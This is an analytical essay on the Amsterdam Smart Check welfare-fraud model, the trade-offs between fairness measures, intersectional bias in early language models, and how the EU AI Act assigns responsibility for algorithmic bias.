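In May 2022, two months after the Participation Council's advice, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Nationality was not among the model's 15 features, so some of those features must have acted as proxies for it.

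The city also tested its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a program. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data by nationality and outcome. Among people investigators had considered worth investigating, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Among the others, they did the reverse. On the same past applications, the false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

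The table shows which groups each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch nationals (30% more likely) | Men (14% more likely) |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch nationals | Women (22% more likely) |

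The developers had corrected only the gap by nationality. When Lighthouse Reports later looked at other groups, it found that the original model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that reweighting had widened this gap. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of such problems, writing that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. His warning remains untested because the results the city shared with the journalists cover only one characteristic at a time.

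### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and the model's flags were about as likely to be justified as caseworkers' flags had been. The model was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

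The rise in investigations may be due to a difference between the training data and ordinary applications. Suppose a model flags 80% of the applications that deserve investigation and 20% of the rest. The table shows how it would handle 1,000 cases like those in the training data and 1,000 ordinary applications, if 7% of the ordinary applications deserved investigation. The figures are invented except for the 7%, which is the share that caseworkers flagged.

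| | Cases like the training data | Ordinary applications |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve investigation | 500 | 70 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 56 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 186 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 77% |

The model is the same in both columns, but it flags 242 ordinary applications where caseworkers would have flagged about 70. Lighthouse Reports considers this kind of problem easy to solve by raising the threshold above 0.56. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more of the applications with real errors, so the city would have had to decide how many missed errors it could accept.

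Accounts of the pilot's accuracy differ. According to an account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method, the model seemed to perform better, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' version is better documented because it rests on counts for each group, which the newsroom has published. But the city supplied those counts, and it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. It could not recreate the original split of its records into training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, although they supported the same conclusions.

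The accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications in parallel. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city with nothing to compare it with. *Researchworthiness*, the official entry on Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, describes an employee who checked the model's label after it had been assigned, which might explain the confusion. Such a check shows whether a flag was justified, but not which applications a caseworker would have picked without the model, so any claim that Smart Check was better or worse than people would depend on results from an earlier period.

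Sources differ even on when the pilot ran. The register gives April to July 2023, Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

### Why did the bias reverse?

Nobody has established why a model that had looked fair on old applications produced the opposite bias on new ones. The pilot was small, so chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the figures would be about 195 women and 160 men, and chance would be a much less likely explanation.

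The applicants may also have changed. The developers had tested the reweighted model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. People who applied in 2023 could have had different incomes, addresses or histories of benefits, so weights that balanced the earlier records might not balance theirs.

Differences between investigators may also explain the reversal. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator decides it was unnecessary. If investigators in 2023 were quicker to clear women or Dutch nationals than those who checked the earlier applications, the model would appear to treat these groups worse, even if its scores followed the same pattern as before.

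Reweighting can shift errors between groups even when nothing else changes. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 3,000 simulated datasets in which a model predicted an unspecified yes-or-no outcome. When a "yes" was more common in a minority group, reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between the groups. But about three-quarters of this improvement came from missing more cases in the minority, about 82 more for every 10,000 of its members, while overall accuracy hardly changed. In Amsterdam a positive result was a burden, so reweighting would have harmed the group it pushed towards one. The simulation does not explain the reversal in Amsterdam, because its models were tested on new data of the same kind as their training data, whereas Amsterdam's reweighted model had looked balanced until it was used on new applicants.

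### What each intervention contributed

Data curation made the largest difference in testing but was the least reliable intervention in practice. Removing demographic features did not prevent bias in the first model. Reweighting nearly eliminated the gap by nationality in the old applications, which gave the city confidence to begin a pilot, but there the gap reappeared in the opposite direction.

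Transparency helped outsiders more than it helped the developers. A readable model could show why one applicant had a high score, but not that the scores as a whole were biased against women. The city's openness with its code, documents and models was more useful. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains how journalists re-tested Smart Check even though European privacy law prevented the city from giving them applicants' records. They sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and sent back totals. The tests confirmed the first model's bias and revealed the one against parents. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, but they saw no sign that any were false.

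The public register did less well. Its entry on Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the program as out of use but still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better than staff. The city expected both before the pilot. The pilot put those expectations in doubt, but a resident who relied on the entry would not learn that.

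The software that tested for bias acted as a supervising algorithm that reports problems without correcting them. It detected both the first model's bias and the later reversal. Without it, the city might have adopted a program that only seemed fair. But it could only check for bias against groups the developers had chosen, and they still had to work out what to do about the results.

Human review alone could not have revealed the reversal, which appeared only when analysts added up employees' verdicts. After Smart Check flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model. These safeguards could protect an applicant from losing benefits because of a wrong flag, but not from being investigated if the first employee agreed with the flag.

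The Participation Council contributed knowledge that changed the features, and it raised the possibility of discrimination before the first test had found any. The pilot seems to justify its distrust, though the groups that fared worse, women and Dutch nationals, were not the ones many people would have expected. Its influence on the final decision is harder to judge. Openresearch.amsterdam says participation was crucial to development and notes that city council members later shared the Participation Council's concerns. But the city abandoned Smart Check only after the pilot, about 20 months after the Participation Council had asked it to, and the Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

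Because Amsterdam applied these measures together, the case can't show how well any one of them would have worked alone. It also can't show how often such projects fail. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of AI systems in use in the public sector are still rare. Amsterdam's case is well known partly because the city disclosed so much, and a city with a worse program might have a better reputation because it tested less and published nothing.

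### Was the project wrong in principle or stopped too early?

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later explained he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with a large bias. Council members agreed to end the project the following April. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

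De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. He conceded that the city couldn't be sure it wasn't discriminating, but he didn't think this was necessarily a reason to abandon it. The uncertainty about the reversal partly supports him. More applications would have shown whether chance explained it, and a higher threshold might have reduced unnecessary investigations. But a longer live trial would have exposed more applicants to a model the city already suspected of bias. Repeating the earlier kind of test, in which flags had no consequences, would have answered some of the team's questions at less risk to applicants.

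In November 2023 De Zwart advised the city to stop, because using the algorithm would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify this risk. More tests could in principle have shown that it was, but no amount of testing or refinement could have met his deeper objection that a city should not use data about past behaviour to judge what its residents will do in future. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the city should have spent the money on staff who could talk to residents in person.

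The pilot's results will matter little to anyone who accepts de Zwart's deeper objection, and the Participation Council had reached a similar position before the pilot began. Amnesty International has since taken up this view at national level. It wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, and wants public bodies to stop using them before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that examines such systems, would allow governments to profile welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions.

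### The bias that stayed in place

When the city stopped Smart Check, caseworkers went back to screening every application themselves, although the city's own test had found their screening biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said the city had decided to return to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents, and pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

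Their criticism is strong because the pilot was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers. If the model was less biased than the caseworkers, stopping it would have left applicants worse off. The pilot can't show whether it was, since the city may have had no comparison group of applications screened by people alone. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said her group had always considered the old process discriminatory. She saw the caseworkers' bias as a reason to change how the city treats benefit recipients, which a new screening program would not have done.

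A draft letter from 2024 describes what the City of Amsterdam does to prevent bias among its staff. A second person checks every decision on an application, and employees can take an optional course on working without prejudice. Staff don't ask about religion or origin and don't record them. This keeps the information out of individual decisions but makes it harder to measure whether caseworkers treat people of different origins alike. Complaints are a poor substitute for that measurement, because applicants see only their own files and have little reason to describe their treatment as discrimination. The city received 301 complaints about how welfare staff had treated people between 2021 and 2023, but since 2020 it had registered only four with "discrimination" in the subject description.

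The draft has a note to cite an analysis of the Smart Check pilot. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times, and it doesn't seem to have published one since.

The UWV, a national benefits agency, analysed fines issued by its own fraud unit and found that people with non-Dutch surnames were fined more often and more harshly, the opposite of what Amsterdam had found among its caseworkers. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that the agency's board had had the analysis since December when journalists revealed it the following October, and that the minister for social affairs then called for a thorough investigation.

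## Is removing bias ever a purely technical task?

Robertson and colleagues write, "De-biasing AI systems is always a more-than-technical activity". Their reason is that the work involves several stages and parties, but this alone doesn't establish the claim. Keeping an airliner safe also involves several parties, from designers to mechanics, yet much of that work is technical.

A task is purely technical if engineers can finish it with the system, its data and sound methods, without having to decide whose interests matter more. Removing bias is not purely technical if someone must choose a fairness measure, choose the groups to compare and decide whether to build the system at all, and if neither data nor mathematics can settle these choices. A single biased system that engineers could repair without any such choice would refute the claim that removing bias is never purely technical.

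### Why fairness measures conflict

Choosing a measure would be a formality if a good system could satisfy them all. A short derivation shows why it usually can't. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FDR its false discovery rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the program catches. The program then rightly flags p × TPR of the group and wrongly flags (1 − p) × FPR of it. Since FDR is the share of flags that are wrong, dividing the wrong flags by the right ones gives

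[(1 − p) × FPR] / (p × TPR) = FDR / (1 − FDR)

and therefore

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives this formula in slightly different terms. The formula holds whatever method a program uses. If two groups have different base rates but the same false discovery rate and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

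Amsterdam's first model for screening welfare applications illustrates the conflict. The first four rows of the table come from Lighthouse Reports, and the last two follow from those four.

| | Dutch applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
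| Implied base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Implied true positive rate | 44% | 59% |

The false positive share equals FPR × (1 − p), so for Dutch applicants 1 − p is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, and the base rate p is 47%. The model correctly flagged 34.58 − 13.70 = 20.88% of them, which is 44% of the true cases. With these values, the formula gives 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44 for the others. Both results match the published false positive rates.

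The model treated Dutch applicants worse by false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags against them were wrong, but it treated everyone else worse by the other three measures. Further analysis of these figures could not have settled which group the city should protect. Officials chose the false positive share as their measure because of how an unnecessary investigation affects people.

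Honest applicants without Dutch nationality were flagged 1.70 times as often as honest Dutch applicants. According to the formula, the difference in base rates accounts for a factor of 1.67, while the differences in FDR and TPR almost cancel each other out. If the city had made FDR and TPR equal across the two groups, nearly the whole gap in false positive rates would have remained.

The same conflict lay behind a public dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk label. The program's owner, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 Florida defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rates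 were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White ones, so equally reliable labels had to produce unequal error rates. Courts could lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level and keep the labels equally reliable, but the program would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

Some programs give each person a probability instead of a label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for these. They consider three conditions:

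- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% are true cases.
- True cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Everyone else also has the same average score in both groups.

Call the average score of true cases a and the average score of everyone else b. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

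With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, this is true only for a base rate of 43%. Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy the equation only if a is 1 and b is 0, meaning the program is never wrong. The three conditions are therefore compatible only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three can be approximately met only when one of those two situations approximately holds. Their theorem also applies when a panel of human experts assigns the scores.

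Which measure matters most depends on what happens to the people a program flags. Suppose a court jails everyone with a high-risk label for 12 months and releases everyone else. Chouldechova shows that, among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences is the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the range of sentences, which here is 12 months. A gap of 20 percentage points would therefore add 2.4 months to one group's average sentence. If the court used the same labels to offer people support, the same gap could be an advantage. An engineer who had only the scores and outcomes, which would be identical in both cases, could not tell which group needed protection.

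### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out equality on several measures at once, but a more accurate program can still narrow several gaps together. They therefore don't support Lighthouse Reports' comparison of the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. If a better model had caught the same share of true cases in Amsterdam but wrongly flagged only 12% of honest Dutch applicants and 20% of other honest applicants, all four gaps would have shrunk.

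| Gap between the two groups | First model | Imagined better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 points | 16.2 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.8 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 8.0 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 1.7 points |

Building such a model is an engineering problem, and people could want it without giving up one idea of fairness for another. Once the model is as accurate as the data allow, someone must again choose between measures of fairness.

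The theorems also take base rates as given, but in practice these come from records that people made. The base rates of 47% and 60% rest on Amsterdam's subjective label, "investigation-worthy". Suppose the true base rate was 47% in both groups, and investigators had wrongly given the label to 127 of every 1,000 applicants without Dutch nationality. If the model flagged these people as often as others with the label, about 75 of the flags counted as right would have been wrong. The false discovery rate for this group would then be about 48% instead of 33%. The model would have treated the group worse by every measure, and because the true base rates were equal, the city could have closed all the gaps without contradicting the theorems.

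So the supposed conflict between measures may result from biased labels. Chouldechova raises the same doubt about crime, citing figures in which American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, recorded reoffending will exaggerate the difference between groups. A statistician can calculate how much such errors would matter, but finding out whether investigators or police made them requires knowing how they work.

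### Choosing the groups to compare

A fairness measure compares groups, so someone has to decide which ones. Comparing men with women and, separately, Muslims with Christians can miss intersectional bias, which is directed at a combination of characteristics and cannot be inferred from each one alone. In *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues (2021) looked for it in eight versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, early language models with at most 2.7 billion parameters.

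Researchers combined seven options for religion, four for gender and ten for disability to make 280 prompts, such as "An atheist woman with OCD". The options included "not mentioned" for religion and disability, and the neutral word "person" for gender. Eight models each wrote 100 sentences per prompt, 224,000 in all, and a second program rated each sentence from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Among single characteristics, "Muslim" averaged 0.21 and "Buddhist" 0.37, while "disabled" averaged 0.22 and no mention of disability 0.31.

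| Prompt | Average rating | Averages for its parts |
|---|---|---|
| A disabled Muslim man | 0.10 | disabled 0.22, Muslim 0.21, man 0.22 |
| A blind Hindu woman | 0.16 | blind 0.27, Hindu 0.25, woman 0.26 |
| A deaf Hindu woman | 0.16 | deaf 0.25, Hindu 0.25, woman 0.26 |

Magee and colleagues found that the ratings of combined characteristics mostly followed from the ratings of the individual ones. Nineteen prompts scored significantly lower than each of their three characteristics alone. Only two, those describing a blind Hindu woman and a deaf Hindu woman, also scored lower than every pair of their characteristics. This is weaker evidence of intersectional bias than one might expect. A developer who corrected the bias in single words would probably have removed much of the problem, but could not have known in advance that these two combinations would remain.

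Averages also hide differences in what the models wrote. The most typical words for "A blind Muslim man" concerned killings, arrests and mosques, and none concerned blindness. Most of those for "A Jewish woman with quadriplegia" concerned hospitals and illness. Someone checking for stereotypes about disability would look for pity or medical language and could easily miss that the models associated a blind man with terrorism.

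The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers added "Once upon a time" to the start of the prompt, "man" went from the lowest-rated gender to the highest in the smallest GPT-2 model, although "Muslim" remained the lowest-rated religion. A tester therefore also has to decide which uses of a model to imitate.

These models are now of historical interest, but newer ones also treat combinations of traits unequally. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that models screening CVs ranked Malay and Indian women below Chinese and White men. That result doesn't show whether the women fared worse than the separate effects of their ethnicity and sex would predict, which is the harder question Magee's team tried to answer.

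Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Adding five ethnic groups and three age bands to the 280 prompts would make 4,200. Even if the models treated all of them alike, a conventional significance test would show a difference for about 210 by chance. A public agency also has limited data, because it can't produce more applicants on demand the way a language model can produce more sentences. If Amsterdam had divided the roughly 1,600 people in its pilot by sex, nationality, parenthood and three age bands, it would have had 24 groups of about 67. In a group with 60 honest applicants and a true false positive rate of 20%, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere between 10% and 30% by chance.

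Software such as Kim and colleagues' auditor makes it easier to find groups that an AI system treats badly, but someone still has to decide what to record and which small groups deserve extra data collection.

Even choosing the words for a group can require a judgment that no test will settle. Robertson and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the experiment, describe having to choose between two sets of terms for disability. The terms that disabled people prefer might not bring out the bias, because language models learned mostly from older and mainstream text, but using the terms common in that text would go against people's wishes. They also found that "disabled" without a noun made the models write about computer hard drives. Adding "person" or "woman" fixed this, but it excluded the metaphorical uses of words such as "blind" and "deaf", which also contribute to stigma.

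The team left race out of the experiment partly because they could not find terms with a stable meaning. "Asian" usually refers to people of East Asian heritage in Australia and South Asian heritage in Britain. A company that tested its product for bias against "Asian" customers could test the wrong group and be falsely reassured.

A fix that looks simple can also fail the people it is meant to help. Phrases such as "person with a disability" tended to get better ratings than "disabled person", so a developer could raise a model's scores by rewriting users' prompts. But some people prefer to call themselves disabled, and Magee and colleagues point out that rewriting their prompts would create a new barrier for them.

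### Deciding whether to build the system

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) traces many failures of fair machine learning to abstraction, the habit of treating a program as a self-contained part with inputs and outputs. Abstraction is essential to computer science because nobody could build a large program while thinking about all of it at once. But it leaves out the people and institutions around the program, which largely determine whether its results are fair. The paper names five resulting "traps". The cases in the table are not from the paper.

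| Trap | Mistake | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the process that produces the result | Testing a risk score but not how judges override it |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it doesn't suit | Using a face recognition program trained on White faces on Asian ones |
| Formalism | Taking a formula for the whole meaning of fairness | Meta's target for housing advertisements, which counts displays instead of people |
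| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour of people around it | Judges giving more weight to risk once they see a score |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer is a technology | Building a fraud detector when more staff might help applicants more |

Engineers can avoid most of these traps by studying a larger part of the system. They could, for example, include judges' overrides in their tests. The solutionism trap is different, because a developer contracted to improve a program will rarely conclude that the client shouldn't use one.

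In *Rethinking Fairness*, Weinberg (2022) surveys 58 works that criticise technical approaches to fairness. Weinberg reports Green and Hu's argument that equal error rates can't show whether a tool's purpose is just. In their view, even accurate predictions of reoffending can lead to Black defendants being punished for circumstances that past discrimination created. Weinberg also cites Ochigame and colleagues, who argue that work on fairer risk scores can distract from reforms such as abolishing money bail or shortening sentences.

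Calling fairness a technical matter can also serve someone's interests. Weinberg recounts that American civil rights and feminist activists once challenged insurers for setting prices by risk group. The industry answered that fairness in insurance was a complex, apolitical question for actuaries. The debate then moved from whether insurers should sort people this way to whether their predictions were accurate.

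Withdrawing a system is one way to remedy its bias, as Twitter's cropping program showed. An engineer could object that whether to build a fraud detector is a question of policy rather than of removing bias, since deciding against it doesn't make it less biased. That is partly right, because cancelling a program may leave a biased process in place, as it did in Amsterdam. But anyone who repairs a system has implicitly decided that it is worth keeping, and measuring its bias can't establish that.

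### The case that algorithms are easier to correct than people

Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who helped prove that fairness measures conflict, are also strong defenders of algorithms. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) compare algorithms with the people who would otherwise decide. People who discriminate may lie about it, and often they don't know their own reasons. The psychologists Latané and Darley found that people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but participants denied this influence no matter how the researchers asked about it. A manager explaining in court why he rejected a female candidate could also sincerely give the wrong reason.

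Investigators can experiment on an algorithm without reading its code. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", the program that produces the screener from past data. Investigators can change one fact in an application and run the screener again. They can also examine which outcome the trainer had to predict, and which variables and examples it was given. They can then work out how much of a gap between groups comes from each of these choices and how much reflects disadvantages that arose elsewhere, such as worse schools.

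Bias may also be easier to fix in algorithms than in people. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compares two studies he worked on. The field experiment with résumés that differed only in the name showed bias on average but could not show that any particular firm was at fault, and changing the minds of thousands of recruiters would be very hard. In the study of the American health score, the remedy was to change the program. According to the column, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, the researchers also offered health systems free help building a fairer score, and many accepted.

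An algorithm can sometimes correct for people's bias. Suppose teachers write weaker references for Black pupils than for equally able White ones. Only an algorithm with data on applicants' race can learn that Black students do better at college than their references suggest, and adjust its predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore argue that the law could let algorithms use race more freely if it regulated their builders' choices well.

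They also expect large benefits from accuracy alone. They report that an algorithm ranking defendants in New York by risk could in principle have cut the number jailed before trial by 42% without increasing crime. Black and Hispanic people make up nine in ten of the city's jail inmates and would have gained most. The estimate is based on past cases and assumes that judges would follow the ranking, which judges in Kentucky often did not.

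Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, go further in separating values from engineering. They imagine a "social planner" who builds an algorithm for the public good, and conclude that her concern for equality should not change how she trains it. She should extract whatever information the data contain, even if the data are biased, and apply her values when she uses the predictions. A lender would follow this advice by lowering the pass mark for a disadvantaged group without altering anyone's score. On this view, engineers can do nearly all their work without debating fairness, and officials can set the pass marks.

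This division of labour requires a planner who already knows what she values and has chosen the right thing to predict. The builders of the health score chose the wrong thing. Many algorithms also belong to private companies whose aims differ from the public's.

Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that algorithms reduce discrimination only if their builders choose the objective and the data well, and that outsiders can detect discrimination only if the law makes builders keep those data and their records for inspection. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

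Human decisions may also be easier to examine than the comparison suggests. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether either kind of decision-maker creates "unjustified" disparities by favouring members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the motive. The usual approach compares people who are alike in every recorded respect, which can hide these disparities. If a lender penalises career breaks that have no bearing on repayment, comparing only men and women with the same career history will make the lender look fair. The proposed method would instead compare men and women who are equally likely to repay, although someone still has to decide that repayment is what should count.

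### How much of the work is engineering?

Some repairs come close to refuting the "always" in Robertson's claim. When a captioning program labelled mosques as "churches", nobody defended the label, and engineers could correct it without debating fairness measures. The developers needed other people to point out the mistake, but only because they lacked knowledge, not because interests conflicted. The error rates in *Gender Shades* were a similar case. Robertson's claim could be defended on the grounds that someone still had to judge these errors worth fixing, but the same is true of repairing a bridge, so the point isn't specific to bias.

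The claim that removing bias is more than a technical task is much stronger where groups have different base rates, where people dispute the labels, or where helping one group harms another. Hiring, lending, policing and welfare checks usually meet at least one of these conditions. In such cases, an engineer who uses a software package's default measure is still choosing between people's interests, perhaps without noticing.

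People who work with medical AI disagree even about whether bias is a problem. For *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (2023), Aquino, Carter and colleagues interviewed 72 people who build, use or regulate it. Most considered bias a problem, but a small group denied that it was, and one developer said that "an image is just an image". Yet the paper cites a program for diagnosing skin cancer that was about half as accurate for African American patients, because it had learned mainly from pictures of light skin. Testing programs for such differences can settle that disagreement, but the interviewees also disagreed about whether developers should include ethnicity in their data, which involves privacy and the risk of misuse as well as accuracy.

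One screening manager defended AI by saying that its biases, unlike a doctor's, "are able to be measured". This part of the opposing case is strong. Amsterdam measured bias in both its model and its caseworkers, but it had no equivalent of reweighting for the caseworkers. However, the reversal in the live pilot shows that bias in software can be hard to fix even when the software is easy to change.

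Engineers can do a great deal to reduce bias once someone has set the goal. Kleinberg and colleagues expect such work to make people's value judgements more explicit, because an algorithm needs an exact objective, while a manager can work with a vague one. A college that wants both high grades and a diverse intake can leave the balance to its admissions staff, but before it can train a program to select students, it has to write down how much of one it would give up for the other.

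## Who is responsible for acting at each point?

Amsterdam built Smart Check for its own use, so one organisation could choose the training data, publish the code, test for bias and train the staff. Most organisations buy their systems instead, so control of these interventions is divided between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Even Amsterdam depended on journalists and benefit recipients to raise problems its developers had missed.

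| Party | What it can do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Choose and correct training data, document the system, build in automatic checks | Results from real use, by group (deployer); reports of faults it overlooked (affected people) |
| Deployer | Decide whether to use the system, set the pass mark, compare outcomes between groups, organise review | Documentation and technical access (provider); limits on acceptable gaps (regulator) |
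| Reviewer | Override a recommendation, report a suspicious pattern | Time, authority and extra information about each case (deployer); counts over many cases (deployer or auditor) |
| Auditor | Test the system from outside | Access to the system (provider); real outcomes and group labels (deployer) |
| Regulator | Set limits, demand records, impose fines | Honest records (provider and deployer); complaints (affected people) |
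| Affected person | Report a fault, contest a decision, object to the system's purpose | Notice that a system was used and an explanation (deployer); someone who has to reply (regulator or deployer) |

### How responsibility gets lost

Suppose two employers use the same program to recommend applicants for interviews. The provider collects the results from both and checks whether the program treats men and women alike.

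| | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Employer Y | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

The provider finds no gap and tells its customers so. Employer X could find one by counting its own results, but it has just read that the program is fair. Its recruiters see a few CVs at a time, and each rejected woman sees only her own rejection. Women who apply to X are a third less likely than men to get a recommendation, even though nobody has lied or ignored a warning. If one of these women complains, X can cite the provider's test, and the provider can reply that X chose how to use the program.

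A contract can settle who pays for such a mistake, but it does not ensure that anyone looks for it, so lawmakers have tried to assign the job of looking in advance.

### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes the two main parties much as the table does. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as a party that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a party that uses a system "under its authority". Amsterdam would have been both provider and deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and welfare.

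| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias |
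| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, and tell people that it helps to decide about them |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to an affected person who asks |

The Act sets out a procedure for dealing with bias but does not specify the result that providers must achieve. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what kind or degree of unequal treatment is unacceptable. Earlier EU documents do not provide this guidance either. In *Analyzing the European institutional response to ethical and regulatory challenges*, Cerezo-Martínez, Nicolás-Sánchez and Castro-Toledo (2024) extracted 152 measures against bias from 21 laws, guidelines and reports, but found no clear shared definition of algorithmic bias. A provider can therefore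 follow Article 10 carefully and still have to choose its own fairness measure and limit on unequal treatment.

Articles 14 and 26 divide responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider has to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the reviewers work for the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias, which include reviewers' motivation and how their organisation arranges work, as well as the design of the software. For example, a recruiter needs time to act on a warning that the provider puts on the screen, and only the employer can give them that time.

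The European Commission's *Article 26* addresses the employer's part. The people assigned to oversight must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. These duties are demanding as written, but a company can easily comply only on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have human oversight.

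Under Article 25, an organisation that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. An employer that uses a general-purpose language model to rank CVs would therefore have to meet Article 10 for a model whose training data it has never seen. The original developer must normally supply documentation and technical access for testing, but not if it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer could then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them.

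The impact assessment under Article 27 comes closest to a review of whether a system should be used at all. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that deployers must describe the intended use, the people it will affect, the human oversight and what they will do if a risk materialises. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a program to screen CVs is exempt, although a mistake by the program can lead to someone being denied a job. Deployers that must carry out the assessment need not consult the people the system will affect.

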